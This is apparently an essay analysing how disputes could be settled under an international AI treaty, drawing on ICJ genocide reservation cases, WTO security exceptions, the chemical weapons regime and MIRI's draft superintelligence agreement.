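The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) sued Rwanda at the ICJ on 28 May 2002 over massacres in eastern DRC, which it said had killed 3.5 million people and blamed on Rwandan forces and their local allies. Both states were parties to the Genocide Convention. The DRC asked for interim measures the same day it sued. On 10 July the court refused them because it found no prima facie jurisdiction. It also rejected Rwanda's request to strike the case from its list, so the two governments went on to argue jurisdiction in full.

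In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2006), the DRC put forward eleven grounds for jurisdiction over Rwanda, and the International Court of Justice rejected them all. The DRC argued that Rwanda had withdrawn its reservation to the Court's jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention by a domestic decree in 1995. The Court answered that Rwanda had never notified the other parties, and that a 2005 speech in which its justice minister promised that past reservations would "shortly be withdrawn" was too vague. The DRC also argued that no state could exclude a court's jurisdiction over a rule as fundamental as the ban on genocide. The Court replied that a rule's importance and a state's consent to jurisdiction are separate matters.

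Its last argument was that the reservation defeated the Convention's object and purpose. The judges disagreed, because the reservation excluded one method of settling disputes and did not affect Rwanda's duties under the Convention. They found by fifteen votes to two that they had no jurisdiction.

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (2006) accepts that a state may normally make a reservation to a court clause, but not where the clause is the reason the treaty exists. It argues that genocide is hard to imagine without some state involvement, and that Article IX of the Genocide Convention is the only article under which a court can hold a state responsible for it. Koroma also considers it unjust that Rwanda, which had asked the Security Council for a tribunal to punish the genocide on its own territory, could refuse scrutiny of its conduct in a neighbouring country.

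Five judges who voted with the majority were nearly as troubled. In their *Joint Separate Opinion by Judges Higgins, Kooijmans, Elaraby, Owada and Simma* (2006), they wrote that a state making such a reservation "shows the world scant confidence" that it would never commit genocide. They asked the Court to reconsider the question in future. But they conceded that the Convention would not collapse if some states stayed outside Article IX, and recalled that the Court had allowed reservations in 1951 partly because it wanted every state to join.

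They also said that a reservation to a procedural article can sometimes defeat a treaty, and gave the example of a state that accepts a human rights treaty but refuses to report to the committee that monitors it. By the same reasoning, if a state accepted a cap on AI training but reserved against inspections, its reservation would probably fail the test. A reservation against the tribunal alone would probably pass, unless the treaty forbade reservations.

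Sudan tried to reopen the question on 5 March 2025. It accused the United Arab Emirates (UAE) of complicity in genocide against the Masalit people of West Darfur by supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, and asked the Court for urgent measures. The UAE had joined the Convention in 2005 with a reservation that "makes a reservation with respect to article 9" and then repeats most of that article. It doesn't state what effect the reservation has, and it leaves out the words about a state's responsibility for genocide. Sudan argued that the Court might therefore still be able to hear claims about that responsibility, and that the reservation was invalid if the Court could not.

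The International Court of Justice ruled in *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* on 5 May 2025, two months after Sudan filed. The majority found the reservation clear enough, because Article IX treats state responsibility as one of the disputes about "interpretation, application or fulfilment", and the UAE had excluded all of those. The judges followed the Rwanda judgment on the reservation's validity. They refused interim measures by fourteen votes to two for lack of prima facie jurisdiction. They then removed the case from the Court's list by nine votes to seven, reasoning that the Court manifestly had no jurisdiction and that keeping a hopeless case would not serve the sound administration of justice.

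Five of the seven judges who opposed the removal had agreed that no measures could be ordered. They objected to the procedure, as did the judge appointed by Sudan. Bhandari and colleagues point out that the Court had removed only two earlier cases in this way, both in 1999, when Yugoslavia had offered no argument against the Spanish and US reservations. Sudan had offered several, in a hearing that gave each side two hours to cover every condition for interim measures. The judges write that the decision "in effect punishes Sudan for seeking provisional measures", because the Court would have had no procedure for dismissing the case so early if Sudan had not requested them.

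The seventh, Judge Yusuf, would have gone further. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of his dissent, he thought an order on interim measures could never finally settle jurisdiction over the merits. Opinio Juris' *The End of Treaty Reservations as We Know Them* (2025) defends the majority against him and argues that a court may manage its caseload by dropping cases with no plausible basis. It also notes that he avoided the central question of what the reservation did.

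The majority probably read the reservation correctly, and a full hearing would probably have ended the same way. But the dissenters are right that dismissing a case at this stage discourages states from requesting interim measures. A state that suspects a dangerous training run in an area the other side has excluded from the tribunal's jurisdiction might lose its whole case within weeks because it asked for an urgent order. An AI agreement could prevent this with a sentence allowing the claimant to file full written arguments on jurisdiction before the tribunal dismisses a case.

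The Court ended both rulings by reminding states that they must keep their promises under the Convention whether or not a court can judge them. Defenders of limited consent rely heavily on this point, because the duty remains and other governments can still press for compliance. They can also point out that states sometimes withdraw their exclusions. Rwanda withdrew its reservation in 2008, and on 26 June 2026 the DRC sued it again. According to Just Security's *DRC Takes Rwanda to the ICJ*, the new case relies on the Genocide Convention and three human rights treaties. Sudan told the Court that twelve states had withdrawn reservations to Article IX, and Orakhelashvili, in *From Rwanda to Sudan*, counts about sixteen that remain.

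The withdrawal of reservations is real progress, but it is too slow for genocide law and even more so for AI. The DRC waited 24 years between its first case under the Convention to fail on jurisdiction and one with a good chance of being heard. More litigation could also slow the withdrawals. Szappanyos (2026), in *Genocide “á la mode”*, warns that the recent run of genocide cases may lead states to keep their reservations, stay out of the Convention or even leave it.

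### Who decides what national security requires

A state that excludes "military activities" still leaves the tribunal to decide what is military. Some governments have tried to keep that decision for themselves with a self-judging clause, which applies whenever the state invoking it decides that it does. The best-known example is the US optional clause declaration of 1946, which excluded matters of domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States of America".

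Hersch Lauterpacht, a British judge at the ICJ, gave the classic objection to self-judging clauses in the *Norwegian Loans* case of 1957. He argued that the ICJ's Statute leaves disputes about jurisdiction to the Court, so a state cannot reserve them for itself, and that a state that can cancel its consent after being sued has not consented to anything. The majority did not rule on this objection. France had brought the case, but its own declaration contained a self-judging clause, which Norway invoked by reciprocity, and France lost. The United States also sued Bulgaria after Bulgarian fighters shot down an Israeli airliner with Americans aboard in 1955. Bulgaria invoked the self-judging clause in the American declaration, and the United States dropped the case in 1960.

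Two or three words in a treaty's security exception can affect how much judges may review. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States, the ICJ noted that the two countries' treaty of friendship allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, whereas Article XXI of the GATT allows a state to take action "which it considers necessary". Judges could review necessity under the friendship treaty, but the United States and some others argued for decades that the GATT wording allowed no review at all.

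A WTO panel rejected that view in April 2019. From 2016 Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and it told the panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* that its security was its own affair. Article XXI(b) permits security action only in listed circumstances, such as trade in arms or a "war or other emergency in international relations". The panel reasoned as follows:

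- Whether one of those circumstances exists is a question of fact, which a panel can decide for itself.
- The state chooses which interests are essential to its security, but it must do so in good faith and explain them well enough for a panel to check.
- The state also judges what is necessary, provided the measure has some plausible connection with those interests.

Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014 and the restrictions were connected closely enough to that emergency to be plausible as security measures.

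Later panels used the same method and were harder on the respondents. In June 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency under a matching exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. But it found no security reason for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating a Qatari company's sports coverage. In December 2022 panels ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminium, and against a US requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. They found that neither the global steel surplus nor events in Hong Kong was a grave enough emergency to qualify. The United States rejected the reasoning and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members, so the reports never became binding.

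The panels have the better legal argument, because the list of conditions in Article XXI would be pointless if a state could invoke the article without meeting any of them. But the United States had insisted for decades that it had never agreed to this kind of review, and the rulings did not change its conduct. Copying the GATT wording into an AI treaty would only postpone the same dispute until the first serious case. Negotiators might still be tempted to copy it, because defence ministries can read it as self-judging and lawyers can read it as reviewable.

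### China's complaint about chip controls

A dispute about AI and national security is already before the WTO. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making equipment, and on 12 December China requested consultations. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe 2026) describes the complaint and the three amendments that followed, the latest in January 2025. China argues that the controls break the GATT's rules against discriminating between members and against quantitative limits on trade. It also argues that the security exception cannot excuse the controls because they cover civilian goods, reach companies in third countries and serve to preserve an American lead in technology.

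The United States denies that the WTO can rule on this dispute. When Taiwan asked in January 2023 to join the consultations, the USTR, the US government's trade office, repeated its position that national security issues fall outside WTO dispute settlement.

Jaffe regards both the alleged breach and the security defence as surprisingly close questions, which governments have rarely tested. He cites Czechoslovakia's complaint against the United States in 1949 and South Korea's against Japan in 2019. He suspects that states prefer not to examine one another's security claims too closely because each may want to make such claims itself.

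China's case had still not gone to a panel when Jaffe wrote in 2026, and the US Trade Representative's page on the dispute, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending. China could have requested a panel as early as February 2023. It may have seen little use in a report that the United States would appeal into the void, and a broad ruling against export controls would also threaten China's own controls on rare earths and other minerals. The most important trade dispute about AI hardware has been in a compulsory system for nearly four years, and no panel has examined it.

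### What would be left of an AI agreement

The chip dispute shows how far a government can stretch "national security" when advanced AI is involved. The US controls apply to civilian buyers because the US government thinks computing power in general has military value. It may be right, but the same reasoning covers almost any large training run, along with the chips, the model and the inspectors' access to the building.

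An AI agreement could exclude all disputes that a party considers to affect its national security. A narrower clause might exclude only disputes about how armed forces use AI in operations and about training at military sites that the state registered when it joined. The table compares the two.

| Dispute | Blanket, self-judging exclusion | Narrow, listed exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A company exceeds the training cap | Excluded if its government invokes security | Tribunal decides |
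| A government bars inspectors from a commercial data centre | Excluded if it invokes security | Tribunal decides |
| A government hides a serious incident at a company | Excluded if it invokes security | Tribunal decides |
| A member withholds chips that the treaty promised | Excluded if it invokes security | Tribunal decides |
| An army exceeds the cap at a registered military site | Excluded | Excluded |
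| An army uses a permitted model to choose targets | Excluded | Excluded |
| A member does not pay its share of the budget | Tribunal decides | Tribunal decides |

Under the blanket exclusion, the tribunal could be sure of hearing little except the dispute about money. A government might hesitate to call a commercial chatbot a matter of national survival, and a good-faith requirement would rule out the most absurd claims. But the claim would sound credible for a company's largest training run, which is where the other members would most want an interim order. Negotiators would do better to leave the tribunal out of the agreement, because it would cost money and give the public an impression of supervision that it could not provide.

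The narrow clause keeps most of the civilian industry, and so most advanced AI, under the tribunal. Its weak point is the exclusion for registered military sites, because a government could move a forbidden run onto an army base or build a base around the data centre. Negotiators could limit the number of registered sites and the computing power at each, and let the tribunal decide whether a state had exceeded those limits without ruling on what the machines were for. They should also fix when states can make exclusions. Article 298 lets a state add one at any time before a case begins, so under an AI treaty that copied it, a government could file its declaration the day before starting a forbidden run.

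Disputes excluded from compulsory settlement can still go to conciliation. Under Article 298 of UNCLOS, a state that excludes sea boundary disputes must generally accept conciliation, in which a commission hears both sides and recommends terms that neither has to accept. Timor-Leste started the first such procedure against Australia in 2016. The commission rejected Australia's objection to its competence, and the two states signed a boundary treaty in March 2018. UNCLOS does not require conciliation for excluded military disputes, but an AI agreement could. A commission under such an agreement could not order anyone to stop a training run, but it could question engineers in private and give both governments a way to back down.

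Even a well-drafted narrow clause might fail to attract the states it is meant for. If a defence ministry fears foreign judges and buys models from commercial laboratories, it will want those laboratories excluded too. Each concession on that point moves the treaty back towards a blanket exclusion.

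## The case for a political and technical council instead of a court

If exclusions leave a tribunal with little to decide, governments may prefer to refer suspected breaches to a council of their own. The council could send inspectors, question both sides in private and decide how to respond.

The best argument for a council starts from the technical nature of the disputes. In the data centre dispute, the two governments disagree largely about how many chips ran, for how long and on what. Engineers who can enter the building and read the logs might find out in days, whereas judges would have to appoint experts and then hear both sides on the experts' report. If the engineers confirm a breach, someone has to make the accused state stop. The governments on a council control trade and the supply of chips, which judges do not, so the accused state has reason to take the council's decision seriously.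 A council could also bargain, for example by letting a disputed run continue under supervision in return for access to other sites, and it could correct a badly drafted rule that a court would have to apply as it stands.

A council would also address China's long-standing objection to placing judges above the state, because a great power with a seat on it would answer only to its peers.

### How the chemical weapons treaty handles an accusation

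The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 parties. They make up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has a Conference of all members, an elected Executive Council of 41 and a Technical Secretariat that employs the inspectors.

Under Article IX, a state that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation, and the other state must answer within ten days. The doubting state can also demand a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither of the two states takes part in that decision. The accused state must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, though it may cover sensitive equipment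 and log off its computers. An AI treaty could not let states log off their computers, because the computers would be the evidence.

Under Article XII, the Conference can suspend a state's membership rights if the state does not correct a problem in time after the council asks it to. For serious breaches, it can recommend collective measures, such as sanctions, and it refers the most serious cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

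Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Settlement of Disputes*, covers disputes about what the treaty means. The states concerned must consult each other and choose a peaceful method, and they can go to the ICJ only by mutual consent. The council may offer its good offices, urge them to start a procedure and recommend a time limit. If the General Assembly authorises it, the council or the Conference may also ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion.

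The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, repeats this scheme almost word for word in its Article VI. FAS's *Article VI*, a commentary on the Federation of American Scientists website, points out that nothing in the treaty lets the council or the conference impose a solution. It adds that a state cannot use the dispute article to delay an inspection. But the test ban treaty makes inspections harder to obtain, because 30 of the council's 51 members must vote for one, whereas under the chemical weapons treaty an inspection goes ahead if the council does nothing.

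### What the chemical weapons council has done in contested cases

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after gas attacks near Damascus, and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. According to AP (2026), the OPCW has reason to believe there were another 100 sites. At first the OPCW and the United Nations jointly investigated who had used gas in Syria, but in November 2017 Russia ended the joint team's mandate with its Security Council veto. The OPCW's members responded in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to give the organisation its own investigators.

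In April 2020 those investigators found that the Syrian air force had attacked the village of Latamenah with sarin and chlorine three times in March 2017. The council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its right to vote, the first time it had punished a member this way. Asharq Al-Awsat reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions, with Russia and China among those against.

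If these decisions had needed Russia's agreement, the OPCW would probably have made none of them. Majority voting let it establish the facts and name the culprit after the Security Council had failed to agree. But it suspended Syria only four years after the attacks, about as long as an average ICJ case takes, and Syria lost little more than the right to vote and hold office in the organization. Syria kept its hidden weapons until rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The OPCW sent its members its 151st monthly report on Syria in April 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

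Syria's new government let OPCW inspectors into sites that had been closed to them. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that they had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Asharq Al-Awsat described this as the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. This success followed a change of government, so it is hard to credit the council with it, but a court would probably have had no more influence over Assad than the council did.

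The end of the suspension shows the flexibility that supporters of councils value. According to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the suspension was to last until the director-general reported that Syria had completed every measure the council had demanded. On 9 July 2026 the council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* says Qatar submitted the proposal and 66 other states co-sponsored it. DW quotes the official reason as a "significant change in circumstances". Inspectors were still searching for parts of the old programme in November. The council rewarded a co-operative government before the work was finished. That seems sensible, and a court applying the original condition might have been unable to do it.

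Disputes with a powerful member are harder to resolve. In October 2021, 45 states used Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied within the ten days allowed, largely with questions of its own. No state demanded a challenge inspection of Russia over the poisoning, or of any other member in the Convention's first 25 years. Governments may fear that inspectors will arrive too late and find nothing, or that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. Members of an AI council that relied on challenge inspections might be just as reluctant to ask for them.

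### A council for AI led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) adapts the chemical weapons model to AI. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses humans until it is safe to do so. A conference version, published in July 2026, gives the main argument but not the treaty text. A different version of the treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

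Both texts ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. This limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must be reported in advance and may be monitored, while smaller runs are unrestricted. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Members must keep any larger group of chips in declared facilities.

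A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of an existing model. This would resolve much of the data centre dispute, because the second state could no longer argue that refining a finished model falls outside the cap. It might still claim that it had carried out several small refining runs rather than one large one. The technical body can propose a clearer definition, and if waiting would be dangerous, its head can immediately change a threshold for 30 days.

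The two texts differ most over who governs. In the paper, the Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, which may admit others. It decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's actions. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would work without these two countries, and that a small council can respond faster. In the book, the council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and none has a veto. The book also includes a conference of all parties, which the paper does not.

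| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Book version | Paper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 41 elected members | 15 members, 10 of them elected | United States and China at first |
| Time to answer a complaint | 10 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object | Needs a majority of the council | Needs consensus |
| Accused council member's say over an inspection | None | One vote | A veto |
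| Main decisions on sanctions | Conference of all members | Council, by majority | Council, by consensus |

### From complaint to remedy

Article XI is nearly identical in the two texts. If State A suspects State B of a breach, it notifies B, the council and the head of the technical body. B must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The commentary in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies says the five-day deadline is half the one for chemical weapons because digital developments move quickly, and suggests that even five days may be too long.

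If A is not satisfied, it can ask the council to adjudicate and order a challenge inspection. The council may share what it knows, have the technical body collect documents, and hold closed technical sessions. Once the council calls an inspection, B must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. If the council acted at once, inspectors could be inside the building about a week after A complained.

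The council might not act quickly, because Article XI sets no deadline for it. The accused state has five days to answer, but the council can take as long as it likes to call an inspection or decide whether there was a breach. This gap is odd, because Scher and colleagues hope the procedure will be fast enough to persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they use force. A fixed period for the council's decision would be easy to add.

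If the council finds a state in breach, it can require extra monitoring, restrict the state's AI activities or make the state give up hardware. It can also call for sanctions, or recommend that members take the forcible measures described in Article XII.

Both texts give the technical body a power similar to interim measures, though neither mentions them. If monitoring of a declared run reveals worrying capabilities, the body can order a pause until it considers the run safe. A government that discovers a run on its territory that exceeds the cap must halt and report it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. The technical body can order a pause without a hearing or a finding of jurisdiction, so it could act faster than any court. In the paper, however, the United States could veto a pause in an American run and China could veto one in a Chinese run.

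### When the accused state sits on the council

MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement suggests that the council could serve as a "neutral arbitrator". That may fairly describe its role in a dispute between Brazil and Japan. But if either the United States or China accuses the other, the paper's consensus rule lets the accused state block the inspection, the finding of a breach and every remedy. Small members would be in the position Cyprus feared in 1976, with two rivals interpreting the rules for them and perhaps trading concessions over their cases.

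Requiring an accused member to abstain would work reasonably well in the book's council of 15, but in a council of two it would leave the accuser to decide the case alone.

Under the text proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China each run their own verification using their intelligence services, so neither depends on the council to catch the other. The technical body must give both of them everything it collects. A declared run above 10^22 FLOP cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. Each government would therefore know a good deal about the other's declared facilities before any dispute arose. If China then vetoed an inspection, the United States could draw its own conclusion and respond with sanctions. Supporters can fairly add that a court could not force China to admit the inspectors either.

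The two powers would have more leverage over everyone else. MIRI argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter dangerous projects even in countries that had not joined.

This reply is convincing for declared data centres but much weaker for secret ones. No foreign inspector would be at a secret site, so a suspicion about it would rest on satellite images or an informant. An inspection matters most in such a case, and the suspected government could veto it.

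Disputes under two Cold War arms control treaties are precedents for a body with only two members. In 1983 the United States discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and argued that it broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The treaty's joint commission could not settle the matter because neither side could outvote the other. The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989, under a new leader who wanted better relations, and agreed to dismantle the radar. In the second dispute, the United States accused Russia from 2014 of developing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, the treaty's commission met without result, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

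In both disputes the joint body gave the two governments somewhere to talk, but the outcome depended on whether the accused government wanted to save the treaty. Six years of talks did little harm when the dispute was over a half-built radar, but a forbidden AI model could be finished and in use long before six years had passed.

The simplest improvement would be to let inspections go ahead without the council's approval. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, gave each side the right to up to 18 inspections a year without a vote. Scher and colleagues already limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, which would protect governments against harassment. If the United States and China could each use that quota without the other's consent, they could still deadlock over whether a breach had occurred, but they would be arguing about what inspectors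 had seen.

### Force before a neutral finding

Article XII of both texts allows a member to take necessary and proportionate "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions must aim to prevent the breach, and can include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Outside emergencies, the member must try milder measures first, such as sanctions. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action that meets these rules.

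The member can act without anyone first finding that a breach has occurred. The council reviews the action, but Article XII does not require it to do so beforehand. The condition about superintelligence is also easier to meet than it looks, because Article II presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits has that aim. A company that exceeded the cap to build a better commercial model could meet the condition, and only the tests of necessity and proportionality would then protect its data centre. In the paper, the United States or China could veto a finding that its own strike was unjustified. The book's council would decide by majority and report to all the parties.

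There is a close parallel in Syria, where a gas attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons facilities on 14 April, a week before OPCW inspectors reached the site. The OPCW's investigators confirmed in January 2023 that the Syrian air force was responsible. The three governments were right about who did it, but no neutral body had established this when they acted, and Russia used the absence of a neutral finding to argue that the attack was staged.

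Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty provides. They think explicit rules strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely, and they treat force as a last resort. This is a good reason for writing down limits on the use of force, but not for leaving out an independent finding of fact, which the technical body could make within days if inspectors had access. Negotiators could require such a finding before any military strike, with an exception only where the accused state had refused to admit inspectors.

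The draft also faces a legal difficulty because it relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and most international lawyers would hesitate to describe a training run as one. Because the Charter prevails over other treaties, a council's approval would not solve this problem, particularly for a strike on a country that had never joined the agreement.

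### Draft treaties with neither a court nor a council

Some proposals contain much less detail on disputes. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and place those above 10^21 under national regulation. It draws on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties and on another 2023 proposal, the Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation. Article XII would require states in dispute to consult each other and settle the matter by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice, in line with Article 33 of the UN Charter.

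Article 33 lists arbitration and courts among the peaceful methods, but Miotti's clause doesn't let either side compel the other to use them. His treaty creates no council to hear complaints, although the parties promise to negotiate an agency that would verify compliance and adjust the thresholds. Until they agree on one, they would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. If either were accused, it could comply with the dispute clause by continuing to talk while the training run finished.

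## Would the states that lead in AI accept a tribunal?

The United States and China hold most of the computing power that an agreement on advanced AI would regulate. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026) puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent. If compulsory jurisdiction deterred both the United States and China from joining, the tribunal would have authority over about a tenth of that capacity. Their treatment of international courts so far is the best guide to what they would accept.

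### The United States after Nicaragua

In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ for supporting the contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua relied on the optional clause, which the United States had accepted in 1946. The Court decided in November that it could hear the case, and in January 1985 the United States stopped taking part. On 7 October 1985 Secretary of State George Shultz told the United Nations that his government was ending its acceptance of the clause.

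In a letter quoted at length in *On October 7* (Bloggers Team, 2010), Shultz blamed a lack of reciprocity. He wrote that when the United States accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1946, it expected other states to do the same, but fewer than a third had, and the Soviet Union and its allies never had. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, was blunter about security, saying that the Nicaragua case had made the government worry about its security interests and about the use of the Court for publicity (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Rejects 'Compulsory' World Court Jurisdiction*, 1985). A UN legal official replied that almost every case before the Court raised both legal and political issues.

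Shultz had a point, because dozens of states could sue the United States and it could not sue its main rival. But this had been true for decades, and the United States withdrew only after losing an argument about jurisdiction in a case about a covert war.

The US government promised in 1985 to keep going to the Court when a treaty required it. Two later withdrawals narrowed that promise. The first came in 2005, when it left the consular disputes protocol after losing the death row case. The State Department said the Court had read the consular convention in ways the government had not expected and was in effect supervising American criminal courts. The United States had used the same protocol in 1979 to sue Iran over the seizure of American embassy staff in Tehran, and had won.

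The third withdrawal was from the 1955 Treaty of Amity with Iran. President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and brought back sanctions, and Iran sued under the treaty in July. On 3 October the ICJ issued an interim order requiring the United States to remove obstacles to exports of food, medicine and parts for aircraft safety. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the same day that the United States was ending the treaty, and accused Iran of abusing the Court for propaganda. The United States also left the protocol on disputes about diplomatic relations, under which Palestine had just sued it for moving its embassy to Jerusalem.

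The United States withdrew in 1985 and 2018 before the Court had given a final judgment, and the 2018 withdrawal came within hours of an interim order. This suggests that the power to issue interim orders may deter the United States at least as much as the power to decide the case. But none of these withdrawals took the United States out of the consular convention or the World Trade Organization, whose benefits it wanted to keep.

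### China's preference for talks

China has rarely accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), so it has had few commitments to withdraw from. In 1972, after taking over China's seat at the United Nations, the People's Republic announced that it did not recognise the previous government's acceptance of the optional clause. When it joins a treaty that sends disputes to the ICJ, it usually opts out of that provision, as it did with the Genocide Convention, the Convention against Torture and the UN Convention against Corruption.

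China's reluctance to accept tribunals is partly historical. In the nineteenth century foreign powers forced treaties on China that put their citizens there beyond the reach of Chinese courts, and officials still invoke that period when outsiders claim authority over Chinese affairs. China also has a practical reason to prefer negotiation, because it is larger than almost any state it might negotiate with and loses that advantage in front of judges. Its foreign ministry stated in July 2016 that China accepts no third-party procedure and no imposed solution on territory and sea boundaries. China's 2006 declaration under Article 298 of UNCLOS had already excluded every category of dispute that the article allows, and Beijing cited it when it refused to take part in the *South China Sea* arbitration.

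China has since backed an institution that fits its position. In Hong Kong on 30 May 2025, China and more than thirty other states signed the Convention on the Establishment of the International Organization for Mediation. Under the preamble, ratifying does not commit a state to submit any particular dispute to mediation. The convention also defines a mediator as someone who helps the parties reach a settlement but cannot impose one. A state accused of a forbidden training run could decline to attend, or attend and reject whatever the mediator suggested.

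China has, however, accepted arbitration of trade disputes. Under its free trade agreement with Serbia, a government that receives a complaint has 10 days to reply and 30 days to begin consultations, or 15 if the matter is urgent. If it misses either deadline, the complaining government can ask for an arbitral tribunal. China is also a frequent litigant at the WTO. When the WTO's Appellate Body stopped working, China joined the European Union and others in a substitute system of appeals by arbitration. The United States has not joined.

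China therefore accepts compulsory settlement when a defeat would mean giving up a tariff or a subsidy, but refuses it when a defeat might affect its territory or security. The United States makes much the same distinction. Both governments would probably be more willing to accept a tribunal in an agreement about access to chips and markets than in one that resembles arms control, although the dispute over US chip controls shows how easily a trade matter becomes a security matter once AI is involved.

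### What states have agreed to recently

Negotiators finished four large treaties between 2023 and 2025, and their dispute articles show what governments now find acceptable.

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the first binding treaty on AI, applies human rights standards to the use of AI systems but does not limit how capable they can be. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the treaty's meaning must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They may use the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of all members, which Article 23 authorises to help with friendly settlements. No party can take another to arbitration or court without the other's consent.

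Article 63 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, provides for compulsory dispute settlement, but its third paragraph lets a state opt out by making a declaration when it joins. Between states that have not opted out, either can demand arbitration if talks fail within a reasonable time, and either can go to the ICJ if they cannot organise the arbitration within six months. The drafters took this scheme almost unchanged from Article 66 of the 2003 Convention against Corruption. The United States and China both opted out when they joined that convention.

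The United Nations (2023) agreement on biodiversity in the high seas is the exception. Article 60 applies the compulsory dispute settlement system of UNCLOS to every party, including states that never joined UNCLOS. Article 59 lets states send a technical dispute to a panel of experts, who try to resolve it quickly without a binding procedure. This arrangement would suit an AI treaty. China ratified the agreement in late 2025, and the exclusions it made under Article 298 of UNCLOS carry over. The United States signed in 2023 but did not ratify.

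Under the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement of May 2025, a dispute that diplomacy cannot resolve goes to arbitration only if the states concerned consent. Many environmental treaties have a similar rule, and some governments want to keep it. Saudi Arabia's *Settlement of disputes*, a draft article for a UN environmental negotiation, would have states negotiate their disputes, with arbitration only between states that have each separately declared that they accept it.

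Of the four agreements, only the biodiversity agreement lets a tribunal bind an unwilling state without having given it a chance to opt out of the whole dispute settlement system, and its negotiators took that system from the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. The governments that negotiated the other three had no existing system to carry over, and they either required each state's consent or let states opt out. The leading AI states would expect at least that much control over whether a tribunal could bind them.

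The corruption convention is a somewhat encouraging precedent. About 190 states have joined it, and most did not opt out of Article 66, so they can take one another to arbitration. The United States and China opted out but are still bound by the substantive rules. Compulsory settlement does not seem to have kept any important state out of the treaty, because states could join without accepting it.

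### Which problems call for a third party

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, studied a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations in economics, the environment, human rights and security. She found that only about half had any provision for disputes (*If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions*, 2007). In her later book, *The Continent of International Law*, she reports that fewer than a third of environmental agreements had such a provision, while the share for human rights agreements was about twice as high. The provisions ranged from encouraging friendly talks to requiring adjudication.

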